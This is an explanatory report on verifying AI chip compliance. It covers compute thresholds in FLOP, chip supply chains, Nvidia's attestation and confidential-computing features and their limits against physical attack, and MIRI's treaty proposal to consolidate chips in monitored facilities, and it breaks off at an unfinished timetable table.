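# Chip security and the monitoring of AI computing power without physical control

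## AI chips, computing power and what monitoring has to establish

Training and running advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators. The United States already restricts who may buy the best of these chips, and several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements on what anyone may compute with them. Both kinds of rule require a way to check compliance. Checking is hard because a chip, once sold, sits in its owner's building, and an owner who breaks the rules has a reason to lie about it. Chip security covers the features, in or around the chip, that let a distant party trust what it learns about the hardware even when it can't trust the owner. Monitoring of computing power ("compute" for short) is the broader task of finding out which chips exist, where they are and what they are doing.

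### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is specialised to multiply and add long lists of numbers very fast, running thousands of these operations at once. The usual point of reference is the H100, which the American designer Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, and a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

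A single chip is far too small to train a leading-edge model, so server makers mount several together (eight in Nvidia's standard H100 server) and connect them with short, very fast links that let the chips share intermediate results. Operators put the servers in racks and network the racks into a cluster, which can work on a single training run for months. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment, whereas 100 fit inside a 12-metre container.

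Computing work comes in units of FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which means one addition or multiplication on numbers with fractions. A training run has a total in FLOP, and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on numbers stored in 16 bits. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. So 10,000 H100s running flat out for a hundred days would perform

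10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Real clusters fall well short of this because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If they average 40 per cent of their peak, a common assumption, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals use the same unit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. This cluster would reach that threshold in 29 days. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set outright limits ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in three days, to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take it nearly eight years.

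Anyone who knows how many chips a facility holds, and for how long, can calculate without seeing any code the most computing its owner could have done there. This maximum does not show what the chips actually did.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. The usual conversion, given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, at about 2.3 each, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on specifications on paper and can be quite inaccurate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold over the year, on an index that also weighs memory and communication between chips. Capacity in plain 8-bit operations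 had grown 2.6-fold. A treaty limit set in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that difference.

### Why rules attach to hardware

Ansari describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, sellers can refuse a buyer, and operations can be counted, so a law can specify a number. The other ingredients of AI lack this combination. *AI Chips*, an earlier analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for control, which left the hardware. Electricity is also physical, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has too many other uses for anyone to account for it without far more intrusive monitoring.

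Very few firms can make AI chips, which helps monitoring a good deal. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which fabricates nearly all of the world's supply. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins logic and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

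Of these stages, memory and packaging are better places to count AI chips than wafer production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading American designers took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025 and still take about 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging. Their share of leading-edge logic wafers was only about 11 per cent, because phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same wafers. An inspector who counted wafers would therefore mostly be counting other products.

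Controlling chips gives only partial control over AI development. Huawei's Ascend chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up roughly 6 per cent of chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain, which matters if China is one of the states being checked. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a threshold that catches every dangerous project today will miss some later unless governments keep lowering it.

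### Existence, location, use and stopping

The Verifier is whoever checks a claim about chips, such as an inspectorate, a regulator or a rival state. It may want to know whether a chip exists, where it is, what it is doing, and whether someone can stop it. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next.

A chip's existence and its location require separate evidence. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia, or some other third country, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some of these shipments contain 10,000 chips. The smugglers don't forge chips or need to falsify the original import. Each H100 is genuine and could still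 prove that in China, so a Verifier who wants to know which country it is in needs other evidence, such as the time the chip takes to answer a server at a known place.

A chip can also stay where its owner declared it and still do work that the rules were meant to prevent, because customers rent computing power over the internet. The survey *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which maps the world's machines, cautions that a machine's location does not show who uses it. American export policy has started to take account of this. A new Commerce Department rule, described in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*, requires a licence for any data centre, wherever it is, that supplies large amounts of AI computing power to companies based in China. Monitors may also need to know what the customer is computing, because a treaty might permit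 a climate simulation and forbid an AI training run, or the reverse, and Ansari notes that a power meter cannot distinguish the two.

Detecting a violation does not stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states do with nuclear material, but when it finds apparent non-compliance, it mainly reports to the United Nations Security Council and leaves enforcement to governments. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between verification and enforcement for AI. The Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling, also leaves this gap. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 did not require manufacturers to build in remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under such a law, officials could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but have no way to turn it off.

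Whoever controls a building's power supply can shut down every chip in it without knowing what the chips were computing, but they do need to know which building the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten keep this option in reserve for cases where monitoring leaves doubt.

### Keys, firmware and tampering

Nearly all remote checks on a chip depend on digital signatures. The chip holds a private key, a very large secret number, which is paired with a public key that anyone may see. It uses the private key to calculate a short code, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the message, but forging a matching signature without the private key is infeasible. The check fails if even one character of the message is altered. The Verifier sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that an old signature cannot be reused. If the manufacturer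 puts a different private key in each chip at the factory and keeps a list of the public keys, every chip can be identified remotely.

Checking a chip's signature shows only that whatever produced it had access to the chip's private key. If the owner copies the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer anywhere can use it to sign as the chip, and its signatures will pass the check.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs the chip's components. It starts the chip, manages its memory and power, and handles its responses to a Verifier. Manufacturers normally sign firmware, and a chip with secure boot checks the signature each time it starts and refuses to run code that fails the check. Baker and colleagues require secure boot for any verification that relies on the chip itself, because firmware can constrain everything the chip does afterwards. The chip can then sign a statement of its identity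 and the code it is running, a process called remote attestation. These checks depend on trusting whoever approves the firmware, ordinarily the company that sold the chip.

An owner with the hardware on a workbench can attack it physically as well, and three similar words describe the defences:

- Tamper-evident hardware keeps a trace of interference, like a seal that nobody can open and close again unnoticed. It keeps no one out, and it is worthless unless an inspector comes to look.
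- Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult and costly. It works without inspectors, but only until the owner has spent enough time and money.
- Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and reacts at once. In one design that Ansari describes, an intrusion wipes the chip's secrets and can blow microscopic fuses that disable it for good.

Writers often call the stronger versions "tamper-proof", which overstates their security. Ansari argues that governance should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do, rather than hardware that nobody can ever break. That seems right where inspectors can reach the chip, but a broken seal is no use on a smuggled server they cannot reach.

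### Tracking exports and checking a treaty

Governments have moved furthest on export control, where the regulator's question is narrow. The Chip Security Act would require chips sold abroad to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", in the text quoted by Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip could each satisfy the draft, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had still to pass. Nvidia has meanwhile begun to act on its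 own initiative, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes its plan to make some overseas cloud providers use a tool that reports the identity and location of their chips for government audits, with site checks after delivery.

A regulator in this position has several advantages. The manufacturer is subject to its laws, and most customers do not want to cheat. The regulator can also tolerate errors, because a system that catches only some of the smuggling still makes smuggling more expensive.

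Rival states checking compliance with a treaty can tolerate few missed chips, since one undetected cluster, if large enough, may be the whole violation. Baker and colleagues call the party under inspection the Prover, which may be a government with authority over the data centres and the people who work in them. The Verifier has two tasks. The first is to confirm that the Prover has described its declared uses of computing power accurately and that they follow the rules, preferably without exposing the trained models, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, whether on known clusters or hidden ones. Signatures from chips are not enough for the second task, because they show that those chips exist but cannot rule out others in a warehouse.

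The two sides also cannot simply rely on the manufacturer. Chinese inspectors have little reason to accept Nvidia's word for what its firmware does, and American inspectors would feel the same about Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the vendor to a chosen Verifier. This would help with distrust of the code, but not with the suspicion of a hidden flaw in the hardware. However, a treaty can give inspectors regular access to declared facilities, whereas a regulator will never get such access to a smuggled chip. Tamper-evident seals therefore suit a treaty better. For a smuggled chip, only a remote check or a defence that acts by itself is useful.

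There are four views on how to proceed. Some researchers want AI chips gathered in declared, monitored facilities because they do not believe today's hardware can stay secure against an owner with physical access to it. Others would use the security features chips already have, at least for limited tasks such as checking location. A third group would add security to new chips or retrofit it to existing servers. A fourth group opposes all such schemes and wants no outside control built into chips.

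## What security current AI chips have, and where it stops

Nvidia's data-centre chips have been able to prove their identity and the state of their firmware to a distant party since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia built this feature for companies that rent computing power and do not want to trust the firm that owns the machines. A regulator or an inspectorate would use it for a different purpose, and how well it would serve them depends on who vouches for what between the factory and the Verifier.

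### One attestation, step by step

The chain starts with a private signing key in each chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses this key into the silicon during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. The key proves nothing by itself, but every later signature depends on it, and the Verifier has to trust the manufacturer's assurance that nobody at the factory kept a copy.

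The chip runs secure boot when it starts. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a "root of trust", a small unchangeable part of the chip that checks the fused key and Nvidia's signature on the firmware. Once the firmware loads, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset. The Verifier then knows that the firmware is from Nvidia, but has to trust Nvidia that it contains no flaws or hidden functions. The Verifier must also trust Nvidia to guard its signing key, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that the chips would accept.

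Old firmware needs a separate defence because Nvidia's signature on it stays valid after someone discovers a flaw. An owner could reinstall the flawed version, which secure boot would accept, and exploit it. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of hardware guarantees for AI explains the usual remedy, rollback protection. The chip keeps a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher one. The Verifier therefore depends on Nvidia to notice flaws and issue an update that raises the number, and on the owner to install it. A chip that has sat in a warehouse for two years may still accept two-year-old firmware, though the Verifier can reject its report for running an outdated version.

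A general-purpose processor (CPU) in the same server prepares the AI chip's work and passes it on, so a report on the AI chip alone would leave out much of the machine. For Hopper and its successor Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel or AMD processor that can set up a confidential virtual machine. This is a walled-off part of the server with its own operating system, which the software managing the rest of the server cannot read or alter. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the AI chip agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt the messages between them. With this setup, the Verifier has to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia.

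The processors then measure the code they are running, which means they calculate a fingerprint (a hash) from it. This is a short number that changes if even one bit of the code changes. A matching fingerprint shows that the code is identical to a version somebody has already examined, but it doesn't help with code that nobody has examined. Altered code could also give a false fingerprint of itself, so each layer checks the next one before handing over control, starting from the root of trust. The Verifier must therefore trust every layer beneath the one it is checking.

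The chip puts its measurements into a report and signs the report together with the Verifier's fresh random number. Nvidia's public web service provides a certificate that ties the signature to a chip the company made. The Verifier can be confident that the report is recent and comes from a genuine Nvidia chip, as long as nobody has copied the signing key out of the chip.

In the last step, Nvidia's attestation service compares the signed evidence from the AI chip and the CPU with a reference manifest, a list of measurements known to be good. The Verifier can avoid this service. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list a tool for checking reports locally, and Corvex (2026), an American cloud company, used Intel's attestation service for its Nvidia servers. But a local check still needs Nvidia's certificates and reference values. In the standard arrangement, Nvidia creates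 the chip's identity, signs its firmware, decides which measurements are good and runs the service that compares them.

If everything matches, the customer's system releases a secret to the protected machine, typically the key that decrypts an AI model. Nvidia says this normally happens once, at start-up. That suits a customer, who mainly wants to keep the model's key off unsafe machines. An inspector who wanted to know what a chip did all month would have to repeat the check, and would still have to account for the time between checks, when the owner could have restarted the server with different software.

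### What customers buy it for

Encryption has long protected data in storage and crossing a network. But the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine could then read it. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that shields code and data from the rest of the machine.

In the usual Nvidia set-up, data leaves the confidential virtual machine only in encrypted form and waits in shared memory, which the cloud operator can see but cannot decrypt. The AI chip collects the data, decrypts it inside its own protected memory, and encrypts the results before sending them back. Each message carries a tag that no longer matches if anyone alters the message. Both ends also count the messages, so they reject a recorded message if someone sends it again. The keys are lost when the virtual machine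 shuts down.

The commercial reason for these security features is that the parties involved don't trust one another. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three such parties. The owner of an AI model fears that the operator of the servers will copy it. The operator fears that the customer's code is malicious. A hospital or bank that supplies data fears both of the others. Attestation lets the model's owner withhold the decryption key until the machine passes the check.

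Demand for confidential computing has grown. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Apple, which is adding Nvidia chips to the cloud service that handles AI requests from its devices, and SpaceXAI, which uses the protection for models that run on Dell equipment at customers' premises. In October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of leading AI models run them on dedicated servers that belong to other companies. On a bare-metal server, the customer takes over the whole machine rather than a virtual slice of it. The protection reduces speed only slightly. In Nvidia's own benchmarks, protected systems ran models at up to 98 per cent of the normal rate, although tasks that move a lot of data between the CPU and the AI chip can slow down more.

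The customer in these cases wants the attestation to be accurate, and the operator would lose customers if someone caught it cheating. An inspectorate can't count on either incentive, because the company it inspects may own the building and the chips, write the software and choose the data, and all of its staff may have the same reason to mislead. Confidential computing is good at keeping a customer's secrets from an operator, but it is much less useful to an inspector when the customer and the operator are the same firm.

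The secrecy also applies to the inspector. In confidential mode, Nvidia's chips block the server's remote-management system from accessing the customer's data and give it only basic information about the card's health, so someone in the operator's control room would see nothing more. AI companies worried about exposing their models will welcome this, because a machine could in principle prove something about its work without revealing the work itself. But the inspector can learn more only through software inside the protected environment, and someone both sides accept has to write that software.

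### How many chips one attestation can cover

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server, and did not yet work on servers with Nvidia's own Grace CPUs. This was a serious limit, because training runs for leading models use tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia has since extended this support, as the table shows.

| Nvidia system | Largest group under one protection | Traffic between the AI chips |
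|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-chip mode | 1 AI chip | none |
| H100 or H200 server, Protected PCIe mode | 8 AI chips and 4 switches | unencrypted |
| B200 or B300 server (Blackwell) | 8 AI chips | encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs | encrypted |

Nvidia says that Protected PCIe mode on its Hopper chips leaves the fast links between chips unencrypted to improve performance, although attestation covers both the chips and the switches that join them. Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt those links at almost full speed.

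The feature reached customers about half a year after the white paper described it, so a treaty negotiator who relied on the paper alone would have thought it was available too soon. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of eight Blackwell chips in August 2025, when the release notes still listed support for only one Blackwell chip per virtual machine. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user asked why the links disappeared when he enabled the protection for eight chips, and was told that support would come in a later release. A user eventually confirmed that it worked with a newer driver. In March 2026, Corvex announced that it was among the first companies to run such servers in production.

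Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, goes considerably further. Nvidia describes the Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain of 72 AI chips, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the system encrypts every data connection in that domain. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 finding therefore no longer holds for the newest hardware. It still fairly describes much of the hardware already installed, and the H100 cannot be retrofitted with Blackwell's encryption circuits.

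A rack is still only a small part of a training cluster. Ten thousand Rubin chips fill 139 racks, and a Verifier could collect evidence from every rack without learning which ones were working together, or whether another fifty in the next hall were contributing to the same work. Any rule with a threshold in FLOP depends on proof of the cluster's configuration. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat this proof as a separate mechanism. They suggest encrypted connections between components as one way to get it, and list it among the subjects that need more research.

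### The attackers that vendors leave out

A vendor's threat model states which attacks a product should withstand. For Hopper and Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks, attacks on the encryption, attempts to reinstall old software or replay old data, and "basic physical attacks", such as using a device on the connection between two processors to record the data that passes. They exclude denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". They do not define the exact boundary between basic and sophisticated, but the threat model surely excludes a company or state that can take chips to a well-equipped laboratory.

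Other vendors' protections have much the same limit. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) says that current commercial trusted execution environments do not include protection against physical attack. It focuses on blockchain projects, some of which avoid the problem by allowing only cloud providers to host the machines. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank that favours using chips for governance, acknowledges that vendors do not typically design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

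The exclusion is reasonable for the products Nvidia sells, because cloud providers keep strangers away from their servers with locked doors, vetted technicians and separate management networks. Under a treaty, the guards and technicians would work for the party under inspection, so these measures would not protect the chip from that party.

Researchers with physical access have defeated commercial trusted execution environments, and Bellemare notes successful attacks even on some smartphone versions designed to resist physical attack. Petrie and Aarne add that serious weaknesses that require no physical tampering are also occasionally found, because the designers of fast processors have many goals besides security. Vendors can usually fix these with an update, so the Verifier has reason to require recent versions. Physical weaknesses in chips already sold are harder to fix.

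Current AI chips also have no tamper-responsive enclosure, so nothing erases the keys when someone opens the package. CNAS regards tamper evidence and tamper protection as the main technical work still to do, and expects that moderate effort could supply most of the other missing parts. The lack of tamper evidence is a particular problem for inspectors, who might find no mark on a chip whose owner had extracted its key. But each extraction would compromise the identity of only one chip, so falsifying reports from thousands of chips would take much more work unless the owner found an easy way to extract each key.

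The exclusion of denial of service matters little to a customer, who will notice and complain if the operator cuts the power. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that no software on a chip can prevent this. The exclusion matters more to a Verifier, which cannot tell whether a chip that stops responding is broken, switched off for maintenance, sold, or on its way to another country. Any scheme that relies on attestation therefore also needs to set how long an owner may leave a chip unresponsive and what happens after that.

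### What a valid report leaves open

Even if nobody had tampered with anything and every signature were genuine, the Verifier would still lack a lot of information.

The operator chooses whether to turn on confidential mode before a job, and the chip can do the same arithmetic without it. Petrie and Aarne conclude that attested software can help verify how someone used the hardware, but cannot stop the owner from running other software that has no checks. For example, an owner could run attested jobs on weekdays and train a forbidden model at the weekend. To rule that out, a Verifier would have to account for all of a chip's time or be able to prevent the chip from working outside the approved mode.

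A measurement also doesn't show what a program is being used for. The same training software can produce a model of protein structures or a general-purpose AI model that exceeds a treaty limit, with the same fingerprint in both cases. The data and settings differ, but they usually arrive later over an encrypted connection. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on ways to extend the record. As Petrie and Aarne describe EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the CPU and the AI chip sign a record of the software that the machine loads first, and a temporary key signs the code and data it loads afterwards. An auditor with the complete logs can check them against the signatures and work out what the machine did.

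This would show fairly well what the chips were used for, but the auditor has to see the logs, which include the code and data. A company may accept that from an auditor it has chosen, but it is much less likely to accept it from a rival state. Petrie and Aarne discuss automated checks that would issue a certificate of compliance and reveal nothing else, but everyone would have to agree on the program that does the checking.

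Counting operations would be a simpler way to check thresholds. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and a Verifier with reliable daily figures from every chip could compare their sum with the limit. The H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But Ansari points out that engineers added them for debugging and that firmware interfaces give access to them. He considers them the weakest of the proposed ways to meter a chip against an adversary, though useful where the provider cooperates. He classes on-chip metering in general as research and development.

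Nvidia's chips disable the counters in full confidential mode, because someone who could watch them might work out what a customer's program was doing. A separate mode for developers keeps the encryption on and leaves the counters enabled. An owner who wants the strongest protection for a workload currently has to give up the readings that would help to measure it. A future design could allow both by using the counters to produce a signed total and hiding everything else, but Nvidia has had no commercial reason to build one.

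Users still have to trust the manufacturer. According to Bellemare, anyone who relies on today's trusted execution environments must assume that the design is as secure as the vendor claims and that the factory built exactly that design. They must also assume that nobody learned the root key during manufacture and that nobody can extract it later at reasonable cost. Finally, they must assume that the processor does not leak secrets while it runs and that forging an attestation is infeasible. Bellemare adds that vendors keep the designs secret, so outsiders cannot check the details.

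A foreign laboratory could test some of this by buying a sample of chips and trying to extract their keys. However, no test on a chip can show that the manufacturer does not hold a copy of its key. With a copy, the manufacturer, or a government that could compel it, could sign false reports about what the chip was doing. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so the Chinese government would have much less reason to trust a valid report from a chip in Texas than the US government would have to trust one from a Chinese data centre.

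### AMD, Google and Huawei

Nvidia dominates the market, but a treaty would also have to cover other chipmakers, and there is less evidence about them. AMD's clearest role is as a maker of CPUs that can provide the confidential virtual machine for an Nvidia chip. CNAS names AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia among the firms whose chips have many of the features that governance would need. But this claim covers the companies' products in general and does not establish that an AMD AI chip can complete each of the steps described above.

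According to the same report, Google uses mechanisms on its chips to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. This shows that a large operator finds remote checks practical every day across many machines. But Google is both owner and Verifier, checking its own equipment to detect intruders. An outside inspector would need Google to hand over evidence that only Google currently uses.

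A Verifier should not infer anything about the security of Huawei's Ascend chips from what Nvidia offers. It would need to know whether each Ascend chip has its own protected key, who signs the firmware and who publishes the reference measurements.

### Why chipmakers stopped there

Sellers secure hardware against its owner when they gain from doing so. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives as examples the iPhone, which blocks the installation of unauthorised applications, and video games that use a security module in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The report finds such mechanisms common in defence, consumer electronics and finance, but underexplored in AI hardware. The reason seems to be mainly commercial. A company that spends a billion dollars on AI chips wants protection from thieves and perhaps from the operator of the data centre that houses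 them. It gains nothing from a feature that prevents it from deceiving an inspector, and until recently no inspectors were asking for one.

Companies may still have commercial reasons to want stronger chip security. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia itself might want control after the sale, because some customers have bought large numbers of its cheaper gaming chips and connected them to train AI models, in breach of its terms. AI developers may also begin to pay for stronger physical security now that they place their most valuable models in other companies' buildings. CNAS expects research on protecting models from theft to help governance too, since the attacker in both cases is skilled, well funded and close to the hardware. However, a developer that runs its own data centre has less reason to pay for chips that resist its own engineers.

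Engineering is the other obstacle. IBM and a firm called Private Machines sell security processors in tamper-responsive enclosures with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of these devices. An AI chip is much harder to enclose. It gives off about 1,000 watts of heat, and any extra layer between the chip and its air or liquid cooling can trap that heat. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts, and an enclosure that responds to every opening as it would to an attack would cause losses during routine repairs. If that response permanently disables the chip, a false alarm could also destroy expensive hardware.

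Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate 1 to 2 per cent of extra cost in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if a regulation required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. For an H100 at its release price of $34,000, that is $340 to $680, $1,700 and $6,800 respectively. These are rough guesses, but they suggest why a manufacturer would not add an enclosure without being asked.

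Even a willing manufacturer would need years to make its chips secure. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to put changes into all the leading designs, and mention reports that Nvidia takes three years to bring a major architectural change from design to rollout. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones in leading-edge AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, this process would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the world's stock of chips grew more slowly than it has so far, because older chips would stay useful for longer.

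## The case for gathering chips in monitored facilities

The main proposal to gather AI chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose leaders expect artificial superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

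The reasoning about chips would apply to any strict limit on training, so a reader can accept it without accepting the forecast of extinction. The MIRI researchers tolerate so few gaps because they think a single successful violation anywhere could lead to extinction.

### From a training limit to known places

Rival states will keep to a limit on training only if each can check the other. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They therefore reject schemes that rely on owners to volunteer their chips for monitoring, because some owners would refuse and nobody would trust the rest.

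The MIRI researchers don't believe that today's chips can report on themselves reliably when a state is trying to evade monitoring, although chips could do this in principle. They expect current technology to contain weaknesses that would let owners bypass monitoring, and they note that an owner could also decline to install the firmware it needs. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier study of verification methods adds that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location. Nvidia's own threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which supports this point.

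If nobody can rely on the chips' reports, inspectors have to examine the hardware in person. They could count the chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras. According to MIRI, this could begin almost immediately with current technology. But inspectors can only visit chips whose location they know.

The argument so far supports only a register of chip locations. The case for moving some chips is that inspectors are scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 nuclear facilities, using some 1,400 cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need. Many of these probably hold few or no AI chips, but no inspectorate could permanently staff even a tenth of them. The draft treaty therefore forbids governments from spreading their chips over more sites than inspectors can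 monitor, and lets the inspectorate demand further consolidation.

Scher and colleagues call gathering chips in monitored facilities "the only feasible option short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles of AI chips", because current chips have limited security. They concede that centralisation "might not be strictly necessary" if there were other ways to monitor chips. They think a few years of work on chip security could allow confident remote monitoring, and their draft commits the coalition to that work. Their disagreement with supporters of secure chips is therefore mainly about what to do in the meantime.

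Whether "only" is justified depends on the adversary. The claim is plausible when the adversary is a government that can take chips to a laboratory, but much weaker evidence may be enough for a regulator worried about smugglers and careless companies.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. They are answering critics who would ignore existing chips because newly made ones will soon outnumber them. On their assumptions, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under three hours, even if the world had a hundred times as many monitored chips. Plans to retrofit old chips with monitoring devices also depend on finding the chips first.

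### How the chips would come under monitoring

The draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing power, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Two standard H100 servers, with eight chips each, are just within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it. Seven of Google's TPUv7 chips would also exceed it, because each is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. Smaller sets can stay where they are if their owners do not link them or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

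Every owner of a covered cluster must first report it to the national government. Within 120 days, the government must give the treaty's inspectorate a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

Each government also searches its own territory for clusters that owners have not reported. It can compare the declarations with the sales records of chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. It can interview the technicians who build data centres, or run sting operations against illegal dealers. Scher and colleagues also suggest incentives, such as cheap electricity for owners who bring in their chips. Governments could buy broken chips, which someone might otherwise repair and use in secret. From the first day, any chip that receives a performance or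 security update would also have to accept location-tracking firmware. The MIRI researchers expect this to help against private evaders but do not rely on it against states.

Other countries then need evidence that the search was honest. International inspectors would accompany the national authorities, watch chips being moved, ask for custody records and check samples of the sales data. Inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Any later transfer of chips would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval. Scher and colleagues accept that these measures may not be enough if a government sabotages its own search, and they would rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find what it hides.

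Large data centres may stay where they are, in private hands. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become a monitored facility once it has tamper-evident equipment and adequate physical security. Its chips have to move only if nobody can secure or monitor the building. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move to a manageable number of secure sites, but the owners keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so inspectors can monitor most computing power without moving the chips.

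Once inspectors have access, they can use methods that don't depend on trusting the chip. They can measure a building's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. They can also require slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the chips could continue to serve existing models, but large-scale training on them would be impractical. If no method gave enough assurance for a site, its chips would have to stay switched off.

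### The timetable

The main text of the treaty gives governments 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every covered cluster. An appendix to the same paper describes a slower schedule that begins with the largest sites. The table lists that schedule's deadlines alongside the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the two training thresholds.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline |
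|---|---|---|---|
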